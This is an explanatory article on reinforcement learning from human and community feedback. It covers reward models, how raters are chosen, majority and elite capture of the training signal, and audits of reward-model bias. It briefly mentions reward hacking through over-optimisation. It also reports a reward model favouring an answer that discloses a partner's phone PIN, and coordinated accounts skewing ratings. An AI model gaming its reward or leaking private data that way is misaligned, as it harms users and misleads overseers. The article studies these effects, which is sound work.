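# Reinforcement learning from community feedback: training language models toward endorsement across groups, and how majorities or small groups can capture the signal

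## From human feedback to community feedback

Reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) trains a language model on ratings from a large community whose members disagree with one another. The model earns a high reward for text that people on opposing sides endorse. RLCF is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI credited it for ChatGPT's behaviour. In ordinary RLHF, a company usually hires people to judge the model's answers and pools their judgements. RLCF changes who the judges are and how their judgements are combined, and therefore who influences the model's behaviour.

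### How RLHF works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe. A model that has only been pretrained on web text continues whatever text it receives, so if given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with the same question about Germany. Developers first train it on many questions with good answers to teach it the format. RLHF starts from the resulting model and has three steps.

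The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and human raters pick the best one, rank them all or give each a mark. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established this method, labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

A separate reward model then learns to predict those judgements. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single numerical score. Training needs far more scores than people could supply by hand, so the reward model supplies them.

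Finally, the developers train the language model itself, called the policy at this stage. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

The reward model usually rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

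Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. The researchers used this model to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs from people's choices between video clips a second or two long.

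Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one and large when it scores much lower.

The training of the policy then follows this objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the answers y that the policy π writes to prompts x. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the policy from before this step. Each time the policy writes an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, that answer adds about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten) to the measure. The developer sets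 β, the weight on the penalty. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model, even where moving away would raise the score.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's judgments. It learned from a limited set of answers, so a policy trained without the penalty will sooner or later find text that scores well but that nobody would like. This failure is called over-optimisation. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons, but Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that they raise the same questions about raters.

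### One reward for everybody

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the rater. Suppose 70% of the recorded choices favour answer A over answer B. Every rater might be torn and pick A seven times in ten, or seven raters in ten might firmly want A while the other three firmly want B. The reward model receives the same data in both cases and scores A about 0.85 points higher than B. It cannot represent the second case, in which three people in ten will be unhappy with A every time.

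According to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), the field usually assumes that comparisons come from one underlying reward function and that disagreement among raters is in effect noise. The assumption goes back to the earliest work, in which Christiano and colleagues built in a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This is sensible for a robot learning a backflip. Coyne adds that it also makes sense when raters merely extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, since there is then one set of preferences to recover and departures from it are mistakes.

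Some evidence supports a single score. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When the team split them into five groups and trained reward models on four, the models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. The score therefore carried over to new labelers with little loss. But the pool was about 40 contractors who had all passed the same screening test, so their agreement is weak evidence about people outside it.

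Broader samples give different results. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated 1,761 model answers, with about three raters per answer. The raters differed in 85.3% of cases, though on the five-point scale even a one-point gap counted as disagreement. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, a pattern that random errors would not produce. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differing values among the sources of disagreement, and a cleaner dataset would not remove the differences in values.

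### Average, majority and cross-group approval

When raters want different things, their approval is no longer a single target. In an invented example, 60 tenants and 40 landlords use a scale from 0 to 10 to score three answers to a question about a proposed rent cap, and everyone within a group gives the same scores.

| Answer | Tenants (60) | Landlords (40) | Average of all 100 | Lower of the two groups |
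|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the case for the cap | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Dwells on the costs to owners | 5 | 9 | 6.6 | 5 |
| Sets out the main worry of each side | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

The answer about costs to owners has the highest average approval, because the landlords like it so much. The majority prefers the case for the cap, which beats either rival by 60 votes to 40. Cross-group endorsement, meaning approval of the same answer by members of groups that usually disagree, is highest for the answer that sets out both worries. Taking the lower of two group scores is only one way to measure it, and Community Notes, the system behind RLCF, uses another. Pairwise comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not by how much, so a reward model fitted to all hundred people's comparisons would rank the case for the cap first.

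None of the three targets is obviously the right one. People who think strong feelings should count for more have a reason to prefer the average, while those who see the matter as a vote have a reason to prefer the majority. All three are limited because they select only one answer. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, insist that finding one broadly acceptable response is a different task from representing the range of views people hold. For example, a text that both sides accept is little help to a student who wants to know how landlords argue.

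Wu and Bodhwani also warn that an accurate average can hide large errors about each group. If two equally large groups choose an option with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and a model predicts 20% and 80% respectively, its overall prediction of 50% is exactly right even though it is badly wrong about both groups.

### The name and its origin

The term RLCF, as used here, comes from *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, June 2025). Academics from MIT, Stanford, Harvard and the University of Washington wrote the paper with members of the Community Notes team at X, formerly Twitter. Community Notes lets volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. A note reaches all users only if raters who have tended to disagree in the past agree that it is helpful. X launched the programme in 2021, and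 Meta, YouTube and TikTok have since introduced or tested their own versions.

Li and colleagues proposed letting language models write notes too, while only humans rate them. The ratings could then help train the models, using a reward model that predicts how different kinds of raters would respond. They contrast this with traditional RLHF, which they say often relies on simple comparisons from "a small group of labelers", whereas RLCF would draw on the entire community.

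That contrast combines two changes, a larger and more varied set of raters and a rule that rewards agreement across viewpoints. Either can exist without the other. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also calls its method Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, draws on a very large community but has no such rule. It uses citations as the scientific community's feedback. From 2.1 million papers, the team built 720,341 pairs matched by field and date, and in each pair the paper with more citations counts as the better one. Citations from rival camps earn no extra credit, so a paper that one big school of thought cites heavily beats a paper that every school cites a little.

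The abbreviation RLCF is also used for methods unrelated to community feedback. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), it stands for Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, in which an AI judge grades answers against a list of requirements. In *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023), Jain, Adiole and colleagues used it for Reinforcement Learning with Coordinated Feedback, which trains models to write programs using signals from a compiler and a second model.

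### Majority capture and elite capture

A signal that is supposed to speak for a community can fail to do so in two rather different ways.

Majority capture occurs when the largest group of raters determines what the model does even though others object. For example, suppose an office of ten votes every Friday on a single lunch order. If six people always vote for the same pizzeria, the four who cannot eat cheese lose every week, even though nobody cheats. Ali and colleagues argue that RLHF with a single reward model has the same tendency because it implicitly averages people's preferences and so prioritizes the majority's.

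Elite capture occurs when a small, well-placed or organised group determines the training signal in the community's name. For example, if a residents' association meets at three on a Tuesday afternoon, the few people who can attend decide the parking rules for the whole street, even if they mean no harm. In AI, the small group may be the developers, who, as Ali and colleagues note, often define the norms themselves. On an open platform, it may also be a group of accounts that coordinate their ratings. Li and colleagues want platforms to check that each account belongs to one distinct person, limit the influence of any single account and detect coordination.

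Protecting against capture by a majority can make capture by a small group easier. If an answer needs approval from both sides, a majority cannot get it approved alone, but a small group that passes for one of the sides can block it.

### Where somebody decides whose judgement counts

How developers should recruit raters depends on the raters' role. In Coyne's analysis, raters who extend the designers' views should be people likely to judge as the designers would. Raters who provide evidence about facts need relevant knowledge. Raters who have authority, meaning their verdict binds the developer even when the developer disagrees, need to be a random or representative sample of the public. RLCF relies on the idea of authority, since Li and colleagues call the community the ultimate arbiter of what is helpful. But Community Notes raters volunteer, which by Coyne's standard weakens the claim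 to authority.

Someone also chooses which items raters see, and raters can express a view only on those. The prompts for InstructGPT came from its labelers and from OpenAI's customers, and over 96% of the data was in English.

The form of the ratings also matters. Lambert describes early projects that recorded how strongly a rater preferred one answer on an eight-point scale, then reduced this to a win or loss before training the reward model. In the rent example, that step discards the information needed to distinguish the average preference from the majority's. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on five-point ratings cut toxicity by about 22% more than models trained on yes-or-no ratings.

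Aggregation, the formula that turns many judgements into one score or ranking, mattered more in the same experiments. Keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than first settling each case by majority vote. Some of that gap may exist because merging about three ratings into one leaves the model with fewer examples to learn from. Even so, the raters were the same in both conditions, so the choice of formula alone produced a different model.

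During training, the developer sets β and decides how much weight to give the raters' signal relative to other training signals. The second decision has become more important. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that now includes large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

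Finally, when a company deploys a model, it can place standing instructions above whatever the user types, sometimes without revealing them, and no rater has to approve these instructions. For Community Notes, Li and colleagues propose that every note a model writes still go to human raters before the public sees it. This safeguard is unusual, because a chatbot's answer goes straight to the person who asked.

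## Who gives the judgements and how the choice of raters shapes the model

Developers find raters in four main ways. They hire annotators, recruit a sample that fills quotas, convene a panel meant to represent the public, or take ratings from whoever volunteers. The categories overlap, since members of quota samples and panels usually get paid too. Each method brings in different people, but a diverse pool can still produce a narrow signal if the developer makes poor choices about which answers to show raters or how to combine their ratings.

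### Hired annotators

In 2020, OpenAI used human feedback to train a model to summarise text and surveyed the labelers who had given the feedback. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the 21 labelers who replied had varied backgrounds but were more likely to be white and American. The paper also argues that where people might disagree about what a model should do, the labelers should include members of the groups the model will affect.

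Two years later, OpenAI hired a different group of labelers for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and collect data, reports that 53% were Southeast Asian and 17% American, 75% were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. The survey found no similar information for GPT-4 and later work.

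These figures are a weaker guide to whose judgement entered the data than they seem. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI chose applicants partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers on a labelling task with detailed instructions. It also kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with people doing the work full-time. An applicant from Manila who disagreed with the researchers in San Francisco was therefore less likely to get the job. In Coyne's terms, these labelers extended the designers' judgement, and more varied nationalities would not have changed that.

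### Quota samples

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to collect feedback from a much wider range of people and to record who they were. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. They matched the British and American samples to census data on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies, because an open call would have drawn mostly Europeans and North Americans. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers without guidelines on what made an answer good.

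The sample still leaned white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English. Some of this skew came from the effort to be representative, because Prolific offered census-matched samples only for the United Kingdom and the United States, and each sample needed at least 300 people. Those two countries therefore make up a large part of the dataset.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger and covers more languages. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset's 233,319 comparisons, made by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About 66% of the comparisons are not in English, compared with 1% in PRISM. A data-labelling platform hired the annotators at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Only 2,215 of the annotators belong to the subsets balanced on age, gender and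 ethnicity, so a developer who trains on the whole dataset does not get a balanced sample.

### Public panels

A panel can judge general principles as well as individual answers. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had members of the public write one. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. In total, participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

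The organisers still made many decisions. They screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI, because pilots without that filter had produced poor data. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools did not cover it. They wrote 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They also cut the total number of statements to 275 by removing duplicates and any that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant. They counted as irrelevant a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution could not give the model the means to do so.

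For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to prompts on which reasonable people might differ. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a reasoning model told to apply the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The two agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

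The 80% is hard to interpret as public approval of the document. OpenAI selected the prompts, and the reasoning model had learned from human preference data, so it might agree with people for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. OpenAI's staff and a second automated process then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. An internal review adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals expressed what they had meant. It therefore used their answers as evidence about public opinion but kept the authority to decide. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in such exercises.

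### Volunteers and users

Once a product is public, its users can rate it without pay. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) describes this as a large gain in diversity for ChatGPT, because people in 193 countries could give feedback by January 2024, compared with 40 contractors before.

That number refers to the people who can rate, and those who do may be quite unlike those who don't. Someone who presses the thumbs-down button has a reason to bother, while people the model serves badly may have stopped using it. Collecting more ratings doesn't fix this, because if one side of a dispute is five times as likely to respond, a million responses will have the same imbalance as a thousand. An organised group can also join a pool of volunteers more easily than a panel whose members are selected. Community Notes relies on volunteers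 too, but its scoring rule is designed to correct for differences in who takes part.

### Which groups, and how much weight

To balance a pool of raters, a developer must decide which differences between people matter. Developers usually choose demographic categories because census figures exist for them, but these categories are a rather weak guide to what people think of a model's answers. Ali and colleagues measured how far raters in the same group agreed about toxicity, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, so a quota for conservatives brings in people who disagree a good deal with each other.

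The alternative is to group people by their judgements. Huang and colleagues mapped participants in two dimensions based on their votes, then used a clustering algorithm to split them into two opinion groups. They scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated agreement rates and kept those that reached 0.723, which is the score when about 85% of each group agree. This method finds divisions that nobody thought to ask about, but only if the statements bring them out, so it cannot detect a dispute about religion if no statement touches on religion.

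Developers can also correct an unbalanced pool by giving some raters more weight. If people over 60 make up a fifth of the population but only ten of 200 raters, reweighting makes those ten supply a fifth of the signal. But it cannot make them typical of older people. If all ten are enthusiastic early adopters, reweighting gives them more influence while the views of less enthusiastic older people are still missing.

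In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested selection and reweighting on 1,394 PRISM raters. They drew a panel of 145 using the lottery that organisers of citizens' assemblies use to meet quotas. The panel matched American adults on seven attributes, including religion, education and age, to within about 10% of each target, although only 56 of its members were in the United States. Each quota covered a single attribute, so a panel could have the right shares of women and over-60s but no women over 60.

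One model learned only from the panel. A second learned from everybody, with each rater weighted by π_i, the probability that the lottery would pick that rater:

L = Σ π_i L_i / Σ π_i

Here L_i is the average training loss on rater i's comparisons. Because it is an average, a rater who supplied 200 comparisons counts no more than one with the same π_i who supplied 20. Sana and colleagues prove that this weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery might draw.

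Sana and colleagues tested the models on 3,000 questions based on the public constitution from Collective Constitutional AI, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge. Against a model trained on the unweighted pool, the weighted model won 52.0% of the time and the panel model won 61.8% of the time. Weighting and drawing a panel have the same objective on average, so demographic balance alone cannot explain why the panel did so much better. The researchers trained on a single draw, and the 145 people selected may have had views unusually close to the constitution. The small gain from weighting is hard to attribute to balance, because weighting also removed the extra influence of prolific raters. The experiment suggests that balancing the pool helps somewhat, at least according to an AI judge.

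### Why similar answers hide disagreement

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters with a separate survey of 15,000 people. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and picked one of four answers. For most prompts, two answers leaned opposite ways on one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. The first dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy. The other two answers were a balanced one and the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

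People in every country differed widely, but the 21 language models that answered the same prompts in English scored almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of the human scores. When the researchers drew four answers independently from one model, as developers usually do to collect preferences, the set included at least one traditional answer in 15% of cases and at least one survival answer in 30%.

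Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and the model produces four secular messages of condolence. A devout rater and an atheist both choose the shortest. The reward model learns that short condolences are good but learns nothing about faith, because a comparison only gives information about how the answers differ. The two raters would have disagreed if one message had mentioned God, but their recorded choices are identical. Recruiting a thousand more devout raters to compare the same messages would only reinforce the preference for short ones.

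Zhang and colleagues then showed that the fault lies with the answers by replacing the human raters with an AI judge. For each PRISM prompt, the judge always chose the answer closer to one value, for example traditional values, so the preference to be learned was as clear as possible. Fine-tuning on the original PRISM answers, which came from 21 different models, barely moved a model towards that value, and the trained model beat its untrained version only about half the time. The team next asked a single model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". Models trained on choices among these answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and with a survival answer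 from 30% to 53%.

The same AI judge picked the training answers and scored the results, and it matched human labels only 86% of the time on the first dimension and 78% on the second. Zhang and colleagues used the judge in the same way with every set of candidates so that the comparison would still show how the choice of answers affects learning, but the judge may have been more accurate on some sets than others. A more serious limit is that the experiment covers only two broad dimensions of value. The instruction to be diverse also lets the model decide which values belong in the set, and raters still can't see a viewpoint that the model never writes down.

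Who writes the prompts matters for a similar reason. PRISM participants wrote their own, which brought in topics they cared about, but each prompt had only one rater, so researchers can't measure how much people disagree about an answer. Community Alignment included some prompts that annotators wrote themselves and 2,582 shared prompts that at least ten people each answered.

### Choosing, approving and counting for more

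When raters must pick one of four answers, the data don't show whether they approved of it. A rater who finds all four offensive and picks the least bad produces the same data as one who loves the chosen answer. This is a problem for any method that aims at endorsement across groups. The "agree" and "disagree" votes in Collective Constitutional AI do record approval, because a participant could reject everything.

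PRISM used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100. These scores capture strength of feeling as well as approval, and researchers can later convert them into a ranking but can't recover scores from a ranking. However, Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are harder to compare between people, since one person's 70 may be another's 50. Sana and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only scores that the same person gave in the same turn of a conversation. They then counted any gap as a preference, so a one-point difference had the same effect as a fifty-point one.

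Giving every rater equal weight is itself a contestable choice. All the prompts in Ali and colleagues' experiment concerned gender, and women saw more toxicity in the answers than men did. A developer who thinks the targets of abuse are best placed to recognise it would give women's ratings extra weight, while one who sees the ratings as a vote would not. For questions with a factual answer, there is a similar case for giving doctors or engineers more weight than the general public. OpenAI's exercise dealt with this by having internal reviewers weigh participants' preferences against safety policy and risks that no single conversation reveals, such as mass political persuasion. That may well be sensible, but it leaves the final decision to the company's own experts.

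### What audits of reward models have found

Since the reward model stands in for the raters during training, researchers can examine it directly. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the opinions of seven open reward models with those of Americans in Pew Research Center surveys. The data covered 493 questions and 60 demographic groups. For each question, Elle had the reward model score every possible answer and converted the scores into percentages that sum to 100. The match with a group was then

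alignment = 1 − (distance between the two distributions) / (largest possible distance)

averaged over all questions. The distance takes account of the order of the answers. If everyone in a group picks the first of four ordered answers and the model puts all its weight on the second, the distance is 1 out of a possible 3 and the alignment is 0.67.

Overall alignment with people depended mostly on the model, ranging from 0.732 to 0.930 against PRISM participants as a whole. The order of groups, from best to worst matched, varied less between models. On the Pew questions, the average correlation between the models' rankings of groups was 0.67, with 0.91 for income groups but only 0.05 for citizenship. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with strong political ideologies worst.

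Some of the apparent agreement between reward models and particular groups may come from models that give every answer nearly the same score. Such a model produces an even spread of percentages, which resembles the answers of any group whose members are divided. The results are also limited because Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, used one question format for the main results, and tested multiple-choice answers, which may not predict how the models score a long reply.

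Elle also tried telling the reward models which group to represent, for example by instructing them to answer as a woman would. The models mostly matched the group better without the instruction. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports a similar failure with language models as judges. When a model was given a demographic profile and asked to rate politeness, only 5 of 11 profiles moved its ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average person. A developer who lacks raters from some group therefore cannot reliably replace them with a prompt.

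In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied language instead of opinion. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, each with a better and a worse answer. They then used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American Language (AAL), the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, following rules that AAL speakers had checked. All 17 reward models they tested picked the better answer less often after the rewrite, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly preferred a refusal when somebody asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred the answer that gave the number when the request was worded as "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

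All 17 models also scored the rewritten answers lower than the originals in what Mire and colleagues call White Mainstream English, even when the prompt was in AAL. The models may partly have been penalising awkward text, because AAL speakers had rated the naturalness of some of the machine-made changes at only about 3 out of 5. The evidence from text written by people is less clear. On 2,365 pairs from social media and other sources, six models significantly favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured the AAL version and two showed no clear preference. Those texts had no prompts, which makes the scores harder to interpret. The drop in accuracy is the firmer result. Mire and colleagues suspect that it arises because preference datasets contain little AAL, but they did not test this by training a model on more of it.

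In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) treated academic disciplines as social groups. They gave eight reward models the titles and abstracts of 2,000 papers from each of eight fields, and assumed that the abstracts were equally good across fields. For every model, average scores differed significantly between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields.

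This probably does not amount to unfair treatment. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only score differences between answers to the same prompt, so a higher average for physics than for economics need not mean that economists will get worse answers. The size of the gaps is also hard to judge. Song and colleagues divided each gap by the model's average score and got figures from 9.78% to 262.89%, apart from one of −111.52% for a model whose average was negative.

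### Separating the raters from other causes

None of these three audits can show where a skew came from, because they compare finished reward models that differ in their raters, data and underlying language models. To identify a cause, an experiment has to change one of these and keep the others fixed.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same preference data and settings, so that only the underlying language model differed. They then had the reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships. In an earlier comparison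 of two such models from one developer, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" and "Love".

In training on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model the team built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from the other two even after 100,000. The experiments used small models and one-word answers, so the threshold is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the 57,750 comparisons Sana and colleagues extracted from PRISM would leave some of the base model's values in place, whoever the raters were.

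Ali and colleagues trained the same models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, all judging answers from the same set, so that only the raters differed. Models trained on women's ratings produced text that was about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and white raters' ratings had a similar advantage over Black raters'. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, which probably left less for training to improve. The pattern held across seven models, so it does not depend on one model's pretraining.

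These effects are real but modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 24 points, roughly seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. The comparison covers only gender-related prompts and raters from two countries, and the scores came from GPT-4o-mini, which matched human experts 85% of the time. The gaps might be larger for disputes about abortion or immigration.

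Written guidelines are a third source of skew. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, using the same procedure. The first model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and mathematics tests. The principles must have caused the difference, although the researchers had no direct measure of how faithfully either model followed its constitution.

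| Study | What changes | What stays fixed | Cause it can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Group that supplies the ratings | Pool of answers, models, training method | Raters |
| Christian and colleagues | Underlying language model | Preference data, training settings | Pretrained model |
| Huang and colleagues | Constitution | Training procedure | Written principles |
| Zhang and colleagues | Candidate answers | Prompts, AI judge | Choice of answers |
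| Elle; Mire and colleagues; Song and colleagues | Finished reward model | Test material | None of these |

The effect of guidelines is harder to separate from the effect of the raters when the raters are human. The InstructGPT labelers followed detailed instructions that OpenAI revised during the project, and OpenAI had chosen them partly because they agreed with the people who wrote those instructions. None of these experiments gave the same raters two different sets of instructions, so when hired annotators all prefer a cautious answer, it is hard to tell whether they like caution or are following the instructions.

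## How pooled preference training favours the majority

Even if a developer recruits a perfectly representative panel and shows it a wide range of answers, the resulting model can still serve only the largest group, because of what comparisons record and how training uses them.

### A panel of 70 and 30

Suppose 70% of raters belong to group M and 30% to group N, the same shares as in the population. The raters compare three answers, and the value of each answer to each group runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (ideal).

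| Answer | Value to M (70%) | Value to N (30%) | Average value | Comparisons won | Fitted score | Share of trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 70% | 0.58 | 99.7% |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 50% | 0 | 0.3% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 30% | −0.58 | about 0.001% |

B has the highest average value, and both groups like it almost as much as their favourite. But suppose each rater always picks the answer worth more to them, and every pair comes up equally often. M's raters choose A over both B and C, and B over C. They outvote N's raters by 70 to 30 on all three pairs, so A beats both other answers and B beats only C.

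Training then fits the reward model's scores to these results as closely as possible. With only two answers, a 70% win rate would mean a gap of about 0.85. Three answers cannot all be 0.85 apart, because if A led B and B led C by that much, A would lead C by 1.69, which predicts a win rate of 84% instead of 70%. The best fit ranks A first and puts a gap of 0.58 between adjacent answers.

Finally, the developer trains the policy. If the reference model gives each answer a third of the time and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the trained policy gives A about 99.7% of the time. Group M gets almost everything it wants and group N gets almost nothing. For every 100 people, always giving A instead of B adds 0.2 for each of 70 people, a total gain of 14, and takes 0.8 from each of the other 30, a total loss of 24.

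Because the comparisons discarded the strength of people's preferences, they put A above B. Optimisation then turned a 70% majority into near-total dominance. Weakening the optimisation alone would not make B the most common answer. With β at 1, the policy would give A 53% of the time, B 30% and C 17%. Group N would do much better, with an average value of 0.41, but the average for everybody would fall from 0.70 to 0.66 because the model would often write C, which most people find useless. If the scores had put B first, strong optimisation would have been good for both groups.

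### What a choice between two answers leaves out

Suppose B were worth only 0.1 to everybody instead of 0.8. M's raters would still rank A first and C last, and N's raters would still do the reverse. A would now be the best answer on average, but the recorded choices and the reward model would be the same, so the data cannot be used to tell a good compromise from a bad one.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no deterministic method can correctly rank options by their average value for every possible population. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model, including who the rater is.

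They also show that the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of winning against the alternatives. This corresponds to a voting rule in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. In the example, the Borda counts are the shares of comparisons won (0.70, 0.50 and 0.30). The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. In practice, these conditions hold only roughly.

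The Borda count scores an answer only by where each rater ranks it. N's raters rank B in the middle, so B gets the same score from them whether they find it nearly ideal or nearly useless. Very strong likes and dislikes therefore count for less than they would in an average of how much raters value each answer.

Sometimes this doesn't damage the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order matches the order of average values if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, with mild conditions on its shape. Careless mistakes might meet these conditions, but disagreements between groups usually don't. In the example, everyone agrees about B but people disagree sharply about A and C.

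The Borda count can work against the majority. Suppose 60% of raters value answer A at 1, B at 0.1 and a slightly worse copy of B at 0. The other 40% value them at 0, 1 and 0.9. A beats B by 60 to 40 and has the higher average value, 0.60 against 0.46. But B beats its copy every time, so it wins 70% of its comparisons overall, while A wins 60%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, though it would have ranked A first without the copy. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to near-duplicates among the weaknesses that RLHF inherits from Borda. Whoever generates the candidate answers can thus change the winner without changing any ratings.

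The outcome also depends on how the developer collects labels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. In the 70/30 example, A wins either way, since it has both the highest Borda count and a majority against each rival.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real data from Anthropic. In one part of the dataset, raters had picked the more helpful and honest reply, and in the other, the more harmless one. The researchers then gave reward models pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to prompts written to trick chatbots into misbehaving. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for one trained on both. The raters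 here differed in their instructions, not their social group, but a reward model that is given neither has the same problem in both cases.

### From a modest majority to near-certainty

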